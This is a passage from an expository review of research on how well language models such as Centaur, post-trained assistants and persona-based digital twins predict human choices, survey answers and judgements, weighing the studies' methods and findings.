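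Binz and colleagues had run Centaur alone on the same task and found its behaviour closer to people's. It earned 54.1 points on average, against 52.8 for people, and they found a similar amount of deliberate exploration. Part of the disagreement may come from the measures, since a model can earn a human-like total without making human-like choices at each point in the game. But the two groups also seem to disagree about exploration, and finding out why would take a joint analysis.

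The third task, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, was new to Centaur. People have to discover whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. The specialised model predicted people's choices better than Centaur did. Running alone, Centaur stuck to old rules and lost track of correct ones far more often than people do. This is a counterexample to the claim about *any* experiment. It also means that Centaur imitates people well mainly when it predicts the next choice of a person whose earlier choices it has been given.

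### Changing what the model reads

Researchers have also altered the text that Centaur receives. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, removed crucial information from the instructions, and Centaur still predicted people much better than the specialised models. Centaur may have inferred the task from the remaining text, so Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, went further, using the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. In one, people learn which trees grow well in which garden by accepting or rejecting trees one at a time.

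Liu and Ding made three changes. They deleted the instructions but kept the record of trees, choices and payoffs. They replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time, whatever else the text contained. Finally, they deleted everything except the key presses that recorded the choices.

Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two when it was given only the key presses. It did significantly better with the original text than with any altered version, so it does use the task description. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't really understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical patterns, such as whether people tend to repeat a choice or alternate.

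The result with bare key presses is the most damaging, I'd be inclined to think, to the comparison with specialised models.

On those two tasks, a model given neither the trees nor the payoffs outperformed models given both. So beating a specialised model, even by a wide margin, doesn't show that Centaur is following the task.

The misleading instruction is harder to interpret. The text below it still recorded the choices of people who had received the real instructions and had therefore often pressed other keys. A reader who is told that a participant must always press J, but sees them press something else twenty times, will expect them to keep ignoring the instruction. Centaur could therefore have understood the instruction and still predicted the recorded choices well. Its predictions of the first few choices, before such a record builds up, would be more informative, and so would letting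 it make its own choices under the new instruction. Liu and Ding also gave the altered instructions only to models, so there are no human answers to compare with.

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) compares models with people on reworded moral scenarios. The models, including Centaur, didn't consistently match people's responses after the rewording. Centaur's and Llama's responses both correlated more highly with people's than those of two older OpenAI models did.

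### Recalling 256 digits

Bowers and colleagues, in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, object that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of the human mind. O'Grady (2025), in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical*, describes two of their tests. Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually recall about seven. The researchers could also prompt it to give reaction times of one millisecond, while people need well over a hundred even for the simplest response.

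The first result occurs because all the earlier text stays available to the network while it predicts the next token. It can therefore copy the digits, as a person could with the list in front of them. Psych-101 includes a digit-span experiment, but training on it evidently didn't give Centaur a human memory limit. The reaction time of one millisecond can only be a figure the model produced as text, because a language model doesn't press keys.

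Both results are failures of imitation, though on requests that experimenters rarely make of people. They are stronger evidence against faithful simulation, because a process that corresponded to human short-term memory would break down as the list grew, even without training on long lists. Binz and colleagues did find that Centaur's uncertainty about a choice helps predict how long people take to make it. But a model can learn which choices are hard for people without sharing whatever slows them down.

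### Evidence about the process

Binz and colleagues offer some evidence from Centaur's internal activity, which they used to predict brain scans of 94 people doing the spaceship task in either its magic-carpet version or an abstract one. It predicted the scans better than Llama's activity did, even though the training data contained no scans. However, the predictions were most accurate for the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, and participants answered with their right hands. The researchers acknowledge that this may simply reflect how well Centaur predicts choices. In a second set of scans, from five people reading sentences, the improvement over Llama was barely significant.

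Another of their analyses illustrates how little a good fit reveals about the process behind people's choices. People chose between two products using ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. From the transcripts, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. Binz and colleagues then improved this rule much as Agrawal and colleagues had improved their simple model of the Moral Machine choices, by looking at cases that Centaur predicted better. In these cases people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority, so the researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies. On a measure of fit where lower is better, this short formula scored 71.7 and Centaur, a network with 70 billion weights, scored 72.5.

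*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues more generally that the same method could fit any kind of behaviour, including behaviour that no human produced. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) likewise objects to treating a match in behaviour as a sign of shared mechanisms. Binz and colleagues are fairly careful here, since they describe turning Centaur into a theory of cognition as the next step. The *Centaur* preprint was bolder, claiming that the model met nine of the twelve criteria that the cognitive scientist Allen Newell had proposed for such a theory, including that the brain could implement it.

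### Later tests

It is now harder to argue that Centaur merely memorised its training experiments. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, on which Binz was the lead author, tested it on tasks it hadn't been trained on, taken from Psych-201, a larger successor to Psych-101. Centaur predicted people better than its base model, with an average effect size of d = 0.28 (standard error 0.10), where d is the difference between the two models' average losses divided by the spread of the losses. This effect is fairly small, with a plausible range of roughly 0.08 to 0.48. It is still no smaller than the 0.20 that Binz and colleagues first reported for new participants in familiar experiments, although they calculated that figure by pooling all responses.

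How far this answers the critics depends on how new the tasks were. Many of the additions to Psych-201 are bandit tasks or versions of the spaceship task, which Centaur had been trained on in other forms. Centaur was also compared with Llama rather than with specialised models, and it was again given each participant's earlier choices. The result is therefore evidence that Centaur can imitate people beyond its training experiments, but it doesn't address the failures that Namazova and colleagues found when Centaur made choices on its own.

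Those failures may not matter for some purposes. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) used Centaur in place of participants while searching for a theory of how people choose between products with several ratings. Language-model agents designed experiments for which two theories made different predictions, Centaur simulated the participants' choices, and the agents rewrote the theory that did worse. After 25 rounds, the researchers tested the final two theories on ten experiments with real people. The better one predicted the share of people choosing each product with a typical error of about 14 percentage points, compared with 33 for a classic rule that people choose by the most reliable rating on which the products differ. Theories from the same procedure with human participants had an error of about 13 points, but they had an advantage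 because the agents had developed them on those ten experiments.

Younes Strittmatter worked on both this paper and the critique by Namazova and colleagues. The two are consistent, because a simulator used to choose between theories only has to be right where the theories differ. The task was also similar to one in Psych-101, gave no feedback and did not link one choice to the next, so the weaknesses identified in the critique were unlikely to appear. Jagadish and colleagues recommend switching to human participants when experiments move away from the training data or when the remaining theories make similar predictions.

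Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute argues in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* that Liu and Ding haven't refuted the approach but have shifted the burden of proof. It remains unclear whether Centaur's predictions on new tasks draw on something it learned about how people approach a problem, or mainly on how a run of human choices tends to continue. Researchers could test this by hiding the earlier choices on the new Psych-201 tasks, which should remove most of any advantage that comes from continuing a run of choices. They could also have Centaur complete whole sessions alone, and give people the same strange instructions they give the model.

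## How training a model as an assistant changes its likeness to people

Centaur's additional training rewarded the model only for predicting participants' choices. Post-training for an assistant rewards answers that are correct or that people approve of, even if people wouldn't give those answers themselves. Developers don't reward the child's answer that 52 − 17 = 45. Someone who would keep extra change given by mistake may still prefer an assistant that says to return it.

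### How a small preference becomes a large one

Much post-training maximises reward while penalising the model for moving away from the base model. Write b(y) for the probability that the base model gives to answer y, and r(y) for the reward. The best possible result of such training is

π(y) = b(y) · exp(β r(y)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose 70% of people would keep the change, and the base model predicts exactly that. If "return it" earns just 0.1 more reward than "keep it", its probability rises from 30% to 54% with β = 10, and to 98% with β = 50. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, point out that a slight majority among the people who rate the answers can create such a gap.

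Raters also tend to prefer the more typical of two equally correct responses, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), which narrows the answers further. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) notes that users can't restore the lost variety by raising the temperature, a setting that flattens the model's probabilities. In the example, flattening moves the 98–2 split towards 50–50 but can't restore the 30–70 split found among people.

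Asking the model to take the other side may not be a reliable remedy, because training can also weaken its ability to do so. Dierking and colleagues trained three models towards one side of everyday dilemmas, such as whether to put the individual or the group first. The models soon picked the trained side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they also got worse at answering from the other side when the prompt told them to. This was mostly because they could no longer identify which answer expressed the requested view, and training them on that task alone restored much of the ability. Companies combine many goals in post-training, so the loss in commercial assistants may be much smaller than in these one-sided experiments.

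### Small losses across many experiments

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* measures the overall effect of post-training using Psych-201, a dataset of about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of experiments. In one experiment, people decide whether a string of letters is an English word. One participant correctly rejected "bunkpunk" but also rejected "seaplane". To imitate people, a model must assign some probability to mistakes like this.

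The researchers compared post-trained models with their base models in three families whose weights anyone can download: Qwen from Alibaba, Llama from Meta and Olmo from the Allen Institute for AI. The base model predicted people's responses better in almost every comparison. Its average advantage was d = 0.11 over models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 over reasoning models and 0.07 over models also trained to handle images.

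These are small effects. If both models' losses followed bell curves of equal width, d = 0.11 would mean that a randomly chosen loss from the assistant is higher than one from the base model 53% of the time, instead of 50%. But losses vary partly because some responses are hard for any model to predict, so even a consistent disadvantage can produce a small d. For comparison, Centaur's training improved its predictions on new tasks by 0.28, about twice the average decline from reasoning training.

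In the Qwen family, the gap for instruction-tuned models grew with each generation, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models got better at predicting people over the same period. Four generations from one company are too few to establish a general trend, but they are evidence against the idea that the problem is disappearing as models improve.

To test whether overconfidence alone explained the assistants' higher log loss, the researchers also measured accuracy on experiments with a fixed set of options, and found that the post-trained models were less accurate too. Overconfidence would raise log loss without lowering accuracy, so post-training must also change which answer the model rates most likely, as in the cashier example, where accuracy would fall from 70% to 30%. Overconfidence may still account for part of the higher log loss.

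The gap was largest in experiments on reasoning and on how people process language. The reasoning result fits the idea that training for correct answers removes human errors. The reason for the language result is less obvious, but a base model is trained only to predict human language, so any further training may make it worse at that.

### A bargaining choice

The effect can be much larger when people respond to how someone has treated them. Suppose Alice and Bob have three rounds to divide $100, which loses a tenth of its value after each round. Alice proposes to keep $80, and Bob refuses. Bob proposes an even split, and Alice refuses. In the last round Alice offers Bob $25, now worth $20.25. If he refuses, they both get nothing.

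A *normative* prediction is based on how people ought to choose by some standard, and a *descriptive* one on how they do choose. If the standard is to maximise one's own payoff, Bob should accept, because he gets $20.25 if he does and nothing if he refuses. But he may well refuse, to punish Alice for turning down an even split. Suppose 40% of people in his position would refuse. A model that predicts a 95% chance of acceptance then has an expected log loss of 1.23, compared with 0.67 for a model that predicts 60%. If Alice had been generous in the earlier rounds, the payoffs in the last round would be the same, and so would the normative prediction, but more people would presumably accept.

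*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions on 10,050 human decisions in games of this kind. People bargained, haggled over prices, decided whether to trust a seller's claims, and played repeated games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. For each decision, the researchers took the probabilities the model gave to words such as "accept" and "reject", then correlated them with what people did.

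The base model had the higher correlation in 213 comparisons and the post-trained model in 22. The researchers excluded about half of the possible comparisons because either a model gave too little probability to the permitted answers or neither model predicted people well. Base models stayed ahead under every exclusion rule they tried. Among models with at least 14 billion weights, the typical base model's correlation was 0.36 higher in bargaining and 0.43 higher in price negotiation, but only 0.11 higher in the repeated games.

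Base models still won about five times as often as the assistants, whether both received the same plain text or the chat format designed for the assistant. Telling the models to predict what a human would do didn't help the assistants either. Base models then won 105 comparisons to 3 in bargaining and price negotiation.

Post-trained models did better than base models when there was no history of play. In the first round, they led in bargaining (61 to 32), price negotiation (39 to 33) and the game with the seller (30 to 23). From the second round on, base models led in the same three games, by 82 to 4, 56 to 1 and 31 to 8. Post-trained models also did better in two datasets without repeated play, by 57 to 14 in one-shot games and 62 to 28 in choices between lotteries. These results make it unlikely that post-training just damages the model in general.

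Shapira and colleagues attribute the reversal to people following normative theory more closely in simple, isolated choices. In the one-shot games, people's choices correlated at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The post-trained models' predictions correlated with it at 0.41 on average, and the base models' at 0.28.

But this explanation combines two standards that can conflict. The researchers say post-training favours cooperative and fair behaviour, whereas the Nash equilibrium of a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is for both players to betray each other. Their data show a shift towards the equilibrium in one-shot games, but don't show which standard caused the models' errors in longer games. Also, the people were playing against language models, mostly without knowing it, so they may have reacted somewhat differently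 than they would to human opponents.

In Psych-201, by contrast, post-training reduced likeness in every area, including risky choice, perhaps partly because its transcripts contain each participant's earlier choices, so the models rarely predict a decision without seeing previous ones. The measures also differ. Log loss penalises overconfidence, while the correlation that Shapira and colleagues used for lotteries mostly rewards an assistant for ranking the lotteries correctly by how many people chose each option.

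### Mathematical training and hyper-rationality

Some models choose as a textbook rational agent would even where people do not, a tendency called *hyper-rationality*. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 language models and 360 people the same choices between gambles and compared both with an imaginary agent that always picks the option with the highest average payoff. The choices of the leading reasoning models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, correlated with the agent's at 0.86 to 1, compared with 0.14 for people's choices. The correlation for people is probably so low because the researchers used only three pairs of gambles, chosen to bring out people's departures from the agent's rule.

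The researchers used open models to look for the cause. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen assistant was much less like the payoff maximiser than the version trained for mathematics, and other pairs of models showed a similar difference. The researchers concluded that training for mathematical reasoning is the key factor. They found no systematic effect from the later stages of post-training, which suggests the shift happens earlier, when the model learns from example responses.

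The nature of the shift is less clear. When Ge and colleagues fitted a standard formula for risky choice, people and GPT-5.1 had almost the same attitude to risk and gave almost the same weight to probabilities. But GPT-5.1 nearly always chose the option with the highest value under the formula, while people did so less reliably for gains and chose almost at random when the gambles involved losses. Another version of the formula fitted about as well but implied that people were extremely averse to risk. So the reasoning models may value gambles differently from people, or they may only be more consistent.

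Avoiding mathematical training isn't enough to make a model human-like, though. The ordinary assistants in the study were less rational, but they were far more sensitive than people to the order of the options and to wording in terms of gains or losses. The highest correlation between a leading model and people was 0.42.

A model can also track its opponent too well to play like a person. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) examined repeated rounds of rock-paper-scissors. People and leading language models both seemed to learn from past payoffs and predict the opponent's next move, but the models based their predictions on a much more detailed picture of the opponent. The paper described average human play, so expert players may be closer to the language models.

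### Predicting how a group divides

Post-training often helps a model estimate what percentage of a group gives each answer. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions on SimBench, a benchmark of group answers the team built. Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where nearly everyone agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as people became more divided, and reached zero when the entropy of their answers was about 80% of its maximum, which for a yes-or-no question is a split of about 76–24. On questions that divided people more evenly, tuning made the predictions worse.

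A statistical analysis in the same paper separates two effects of tuning. Tuning added 6.46 points directly, probably because the models followed the instructions better, and subtracted 1.74 points by making their predictions less spread out. The direct gain may partly come from the study's method, since only the assistants stated percentages.

Stating percentages may matter a great deal, because it lets an assistant report that most people would keep the change even if its own answer is always to return it. Shapira and colleagues asked assistants to predict what a human would do, but read the prediction from the probability of the next word. Asking for percentages in the bargaining games would show how much of the assistants' disadvantage comes from this method.

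Even good assistants still estimate some kinds of answers badly. On SimBench's questions about manipulative attitudes and belief in conspiracies, the best models often did worse than if they had predicted an even split across the answers. More reasoning didn't generally help either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the benchmark, scored 40.8 without extended reasoning and 39.5 with it.

Models newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which dates from early 2025, can be quite accurate when they have a good starting point. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, gave Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 the national result for a survey question and had them predict the answers of groups within the country, such as an age band. With a few examples in the prompt, the two models correctly predicted the direction of the group's difference from the national result 82.9% and 80.9%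 of the time. A simple statistical model scored 76.8%, and a language model that Imam trained on published survey results scored 84.3%, not clearly better than Claude. On questions with new wording, both Claude models had smaller errors than Imam's model.

Imam founded the company that sells the specialised model and doesn't disclose its training data, so the result in Claude's favour is probably more reliable. Much of the accuracy also came from the national figure. Across the newest opinion surveys, using that figure as the prediction for every group gave a total variation distance of only 0.072, which Imam's model reduced to 0.065. The comparison included no base model, so we can't tell from it what post-training contributed.

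Without such a starting point, recent models vary widely in how closely the spread of their answers matches people's. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) asked models what 1,000 simulated US households would do if their income rose or fell by 10%. GPT-6 Sol was the best of the language models at giving typical answers, but the distribution of its answers was almost three times as far from people's, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, as an even split across the possible answers. Gemini 4 Argon was slightly closer than the even split. The models gave only one answer for each household, which exaggerates the problem. If 60% of similar households would save the money, a model that always gives the most likely answer will predict that all of them save it.

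### Other kinds of post-training

Saxena and colleagues also tested "decision models", language models trained to return a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. Developers built them for practical tasks such as sorting customer requests, not to imitate people. Yet the four leading ones matched the spread of people's answers better than the ordinary language models did in the household survey, in an experiment with job applicants, and in 79 of 80 comparisons in economic games. The ordinary models were better at giving typical answers in the games. About 25–30% of the job applicants seemed to choose at random, but the decision models showed almost none of this inattention.

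Training on human behaviour affects a model's likeness to people more directly. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, trained a language model called Chiron on data that included about 1.4 million human decisions. It predicted individuals' behaviour up to 28.4% better than leading general-purpose models, and its estimates of how strongly experiments affect people had 82% to 94% less error. Like Centaur's results, these suggest that further training makes models less like people because of what it rewards, and that a different objective can make them more like people.

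Nobody outside the leading companies can measure how much of their likeness to people the strongest assistants have lost, because the companies don't release the base models. The largest base model in the Qwen comparisons had about 72 billion weights, and Shapira and colleagues also used only models with downloadable weights. In their games, the base models' advantage grew with size. This gives some reason to expect a gap in the strongest models too, but those models may be better at describing behaviour unlike their own.

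## Predicting one particular person

To predict what one particular person would say, a model needs information about that person. Researchers usually supply it through *persona prompting*, in which they put a description of the person, an interview transcript or a list of past answers before the question and instruct the model to reply as that person would. This leaves the model's weights unchanged, so one model can serve as a thousand digital twins, given a different text for each. Researchers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on people's answers.

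No set of inputs captures a person completely, as *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) points out, so a twin always has gaps to fill. It can fill them with what people in general would say, what people of the same age or politics would say, or what it infers from the person's own details.

### What a two-hour interview adds

Park and colleagues had an AI interview each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours. The AI followed a script that sociologists had written for an earlier study, starting with the participant's life story, and improvised follow-up questions. The average transcript was about 6,500 words long. Participants then answered the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, played games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

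The study is best known for a figure of 85%, which comes from its first version, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). There, twins running on OpenAI's GPT-4o matched 68.85% of people's survey answers, and people matched 81.25% of their own. Dividing one by the other gives 0.85. The revision of November 2026 uses a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and leaves out 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions. It also adds twins that read the person's other survey answers:

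| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Basic facts such as age, gender and race | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, with a fine-tuned open model | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% |

Predictions from basic facts about the person scored about one point higher than always giving the most common answer. Adding the interview raised the score by nine points, and adding the survey answers raised it by another three. Measured the older way, as a share of retest agreement, the best Claude twins reached 92%, but always giving the most common answer reaches 75%, so most of the twins' score requires no knowledge of the person.

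The interviews stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. The way people talked seems to have mattered little, since the model scored 68.7% when given a bullet-point summary of the interview. It still scored 67.1% when given a random fifth of the transcript.

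The richer information also made the twins more individual. Among 200 participants, twins with only basic facts agreed with the person 61% of the time and with a model that had no personal information 75% of the time. Twins with the interview and survey answers agreed more often with the person (73%) than with that model (64%), at least on this survey.

Three of the researchers founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, after the study's design and data collection were complete. Other academics can apply for access to the survey answers, but not to the interviews.

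### Games for real money

The interviews didn't help to predict how people played the games. In the dictator game, a player decides how much of a sum to give to someone else. In others, players decide how far to trust a partner or how much to pay into a common pot. With choices scaled from 0 to 1, the twins' average error was 0.27 with basic facts and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers, a difference that could easily be chance. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28. People's own choices two weeks apart differed by only 0.21, so they were stable enough for better predictions than the twins made.

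Park and colleagues attribute the failure to hyper-rationality, the twins' pull towards the choice that earns the most money. They measured eight ways in which simulated answers differ from real ones, such as being too similar to one another. Adding the interview and survey answers reduced seven of these distortions by 46% to 64% but left hyper-rationality unchanged. The fine-tuned model instead contributed too much to the common good. Its error was lower, at 0.24, but it achieved this by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

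One explanation the researchers offer is that interviews reveal how people see themselves and what they say they value, which may not determine what they do when money or reputation is at stake. They suggest adding records of people's behaviour to the prompt, but haven't tested this.

### New questions for people with long records

The Columbia mega-study started from a much longer list of answers. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) describes the dataset, for which 2,058 Americans spent an average of 2.42 hours answering about 500 questions on their background, personality, reasoning ability and economic preferences. Twins built from it at first looked about as good as Park's. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) gives their accuracy as 71.7%, or 87.7% of the retest figure.

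Peng and colleagues then invited the same people to 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies had 164 outcomes, such as whether a person would share a certain article or apply for a certain job. Each twin was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with the person's full record in its prompt, about 128,000 characters. Accuracy here is the graded kind, which gives partial credit for near misses:

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
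|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None (the model's own answers) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 background facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| The full record | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The full record added only 0.014 to the accuracy of a model that knew nothing about the person, and its advantage over 14 background facts was within the range of chance. It improved the correlation more than the accuracy, so the twins became somewhat better at ranking people. But with a correlation of 0.20, the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the differences between people on a typical question. On average, a twin's answer differed by 0.175 of the scale from the answer the model gave without personal information, and by 0.252 from the person's own answer.

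*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports Florès's reanalysis of *Twin-2K-500*. Twins had an accuracy of 0.765 when given only background facts and 0.757 when also given 500 of the person's own answers. The sample was too small to rule out an improvement in correlation.

Switching models made little difference. The Columbia team tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, among others, but the best correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off. Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments, did worse than GPT, possibly because the questions were unlike its training data.

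Some of the errors suggest that the twins were drawing on published psychology. People tend to stay with a preselected option, an effect psychologists have documented many times. The twins showed it strongly in a classic version of the experiment, but not in a new version that the Columbia team designed. A test that uses famous experiments can therefore make twins look more human than they are.

The Columbia twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Park and colleagues found a similar gap between education groups. When their twins had only basic facts about each person, accuracy differed by 6.9 percentage points between the best- and worst-predicted groups. The gap shrank to 2.7 points with the interview and survey answers, so part of this bias may come from having too little information.

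### Why the two studies reach different results

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) explains how twins can have high accuracy but a low correlation. It splits each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from that average. In the made-up survey at the start, Ana answered 7 to the first question, where the average was 6, and 3 to the second, where it was 4. Her deviations of +1 and −1 cancel out, so knowing whether she generally gives high or low answers wouldn't help a twin predict them. The twin would have to know what she thinks about those two topics.

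Most people are like Ana. On 49 questions that the Twin-2K-500 participants answered twice, about 61% of the variance in deviations was stable over several weeks, and the rest was noise. Of those 61 percentage points, 55 were specific to the question and only 6 reflected a general tendency to answer high or low. The twins recovered about a tenth of the question-specific part, while a person's earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of it, so the twins were mostly missing real differences between people.

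Predicting the average answer for everybody was more accurate than using the twins. It scored 75.6 out of 100 against the twins' 72.7 on the original Twin-2K-500 tasks, and 76.9 against 75.8 in the Columbia studies. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the average comes from other people's answers to the same question, which the twins didn't have. Still, it shows that a twin can reach nearly 90% of retest accuracy without capturing much about the individual. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports the same problem in predicting personality from people's own writing. Models with a low average error often stayed close to the population average, although GPT-4 did better on some traits.

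This can't be the whole explanation, because Park's best twins beat the most common answer by 13.5 points. The two studies differ in several other ways. The 2024 version of Park's study reported a much higher correlation, but across questions rather than across people. Park's newer model probably helped, but even with GPT-4o, twins given the interview did much better than twins given only basic facts. The interview format doesn't seem essential, since twins given only survey answers did as well on the General Social Survey as twins given only the interview.

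The most likely reason is how closely the questions resemble the information in the prompt. The General Social Survey covers work, religion and politics, as do the interviews, and the survey-based twins were given the person's answers to neighbouring questions. The Columbia studies used questions about new situations that had less to do with the record. Park's games were also unlike the interviews, and as in the Columbia studies, more information about the person did not improve accuracy.

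Two further results support this explanation. In Ahn and colleagues' study, the twins recovered 13.4 of the 55.7 points of question-specific variance on ten questions about support for policies, but 0.4 of 49.7 on 29 other questions. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, varied the input used to predict people's answers to a personality questionnaire. A prompt with only the most relevant parts of the record did nearly as well as one with the full record, and much better than one with background facts.

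Fine-tuning follows the same pattern. Park's fine-tuned model, trained on answers from the study itself, was the most accurate on the survey. The Columbia team's model was fine-tuned on the earlier questions. On the new ones, the spread of its answers was closer to the human spread than before fine-tuning, but it recovered less than half as much of the question-specific part. A third model, fine-tuned on 170 social-science experiments, explained 7.6% of the variance in deviations on those experiments and 0.7% on 40 new ones.

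Still, the records contain information that the twins don't use. Ahn and colleagues fitted a simple statistical formula to the Twin-2K-500 records, and it explained 15.4% of the variance in deviations, compared with 5.3% for the twins. The formula had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to each question. But the result at least shows that part of the problem is how the model connects the record to the question, which better models could improve.

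### When a short description doesn't help

Many studies give a model only a few facts about each person. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* tested whether such facts improve predictions on Psych-201, the large collection of psychology experiments. The researchers put a short mock interview before each transcript, giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnosis and questionnaire scores where available. The effect on predictions of individual responses ranged from d = −0.02 to d = 0.02, which is practically nothing. It was no larger in experiments on child development, where age does affect behaviour.

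This is compatible with the gain from interviews. Basic facts added only about a point in Park's survey as well, and a short description contains far less information than two hours of conversation. The tasks in Psych-201 are also less closely related to the description than survey questions are. Knowing someone's nationality may help predict their views on religion, but it does little to help predict whether they will reject "seaplane" as an English word.

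If a transcript already contains twenty of a child's choices in a learning task, those choices probably reveal more about how the child learns than the child's age does, so the age adds little. The result therefore doesn't rule out that a short description would help predict someone's first choice, or that a long interview would help in these experiments.

### A model of a philosopher

A well-documented expert might be easier to imitate than a survey participant, because there is much more text to learn from. *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) is an early attempt. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on the works of Daniel Dennett, a philosopher known for his writing on consciousness and free will. They asked Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions, and collected four answers to each question from the model without picking the best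 ones. They then asked 425 people to find Dennett's answer among the five.

Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work correctly identified his answers 51% of the time. Guessing would give 20%, and the researchers had expected 80%. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well, at 48%, while ordinary participants scored close to chance. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own.

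The model looks less convincing when we consider its answers one at a time. The experts chose one of the four machine answers 49% of the time, or about 12% for each, so they chose Dennett's answer about four times as often as the average machine answer. The model also had four chances per question to produce something that sounded right.

An answer can also use Dennett's vocabulary and favourite comparisons while defending a view he would reject. He had published on many such questions for decades, so the test provides little evidence of how well the model would predict his view on a subject new to him. Current models would probably fool more of the experts than GPT-3 did, but that would solve neither problem.

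### Judgements that people get wrong

Zhang and Ma tested whether twins share people's errors by giving six language models the Twin-2K-500 records and running 16 experiments on judgement, most of them about well-known biases. The twins reproduced between 5 and 11 of the effects found in the human participants, depending on the model.

In one experiment, people decide whether to accept a vaccine that prevents a disease but carries its own risk. About 45% typically refuse, because harm they cause by acting feels worse than harm they allow. With five of the models, between 0.2% and 9.4% of the twins refused. Another experiment tests whether an irrelevant number influences people's guesses about how many countries Africa has. The number had almost no effect on the twins, and those running on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct figure, 54, in 99.95% of cases. Their prompts included the person's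 results on tests of reasoning and knowledge, but the model evidently still used facts from its training.

The twins' personality answers were also too consistent. Psychologists measure a trait such as neuroticism with several questions, which reflect the trait to different degrees. These degrees should be about the same for twins and people if the two are to be compared on such a scale. Zhang and Ma found that they never were. More than half of the questions differed significantly, and the link to the trait was often stronger in the twins. For instance, a generally anxious person may be calm about flying, while their twin is more likely to be anxious about everything. This would help explain why twins recover so little of what is specific to each question.

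### Meeting a stranger

Some companies already let people's AI twins talk to each other to find out which people might get along. For this to work, the twins have to hold a realistic conversation and then judge it as the people they represent would. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested these two steps separately, using recordings of video calls between strangers who had afterwards rated how much they liked each other on a scale from 1 to 7.

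The researchers built twins of 710 people from their other calls. Each prompt contained the person's age, sex, education and personality scores, plus three excerpts of about 400 words from conversations. The twins in each of the 355 pairs then met four times, and the same language model rated how much each twin liked the other.

The model's ratings based on the simulated conversations correlated at 0.28 with how much the real pairs liked each other, only slightly below the 0.32 it reached when it read transcripts of the real calls. The 0.28 correlation disappeared when the researchers substituted another pair's simulated conversation, so the ratings depended on what the two twins had said. A statistical forecast from questionnaires and each person's past ratings did better, at 0.33, but the simulated conversations contained some information that the forecast lacked.

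The twins were much weaker as judges. Even when they read the real call, their ratings identified which of the two people liked the other more in only 53–54% of pairs, not clearly better than chance. Their ratings were also too low, averaging about 4.4 where people's averaged 6.0. Giving a twin the person's average past rating raised its own average to 5.7, but it then relied too heavily on that number. When the researchers gave it someone else's average, the correlation between its ratings and the person's fell from 0.28 to almost zero.

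Training the twins to sound more like the people they represented made them worse at predicting real liking. With both techniques the researchers tried, the correlation dropped from 0.28 to 0.09, and twins repeated whole sentences in about 70% of the conversations. The techniques clearly damaged the conversations, so a better imitation of someone's voice might at least do no harm.

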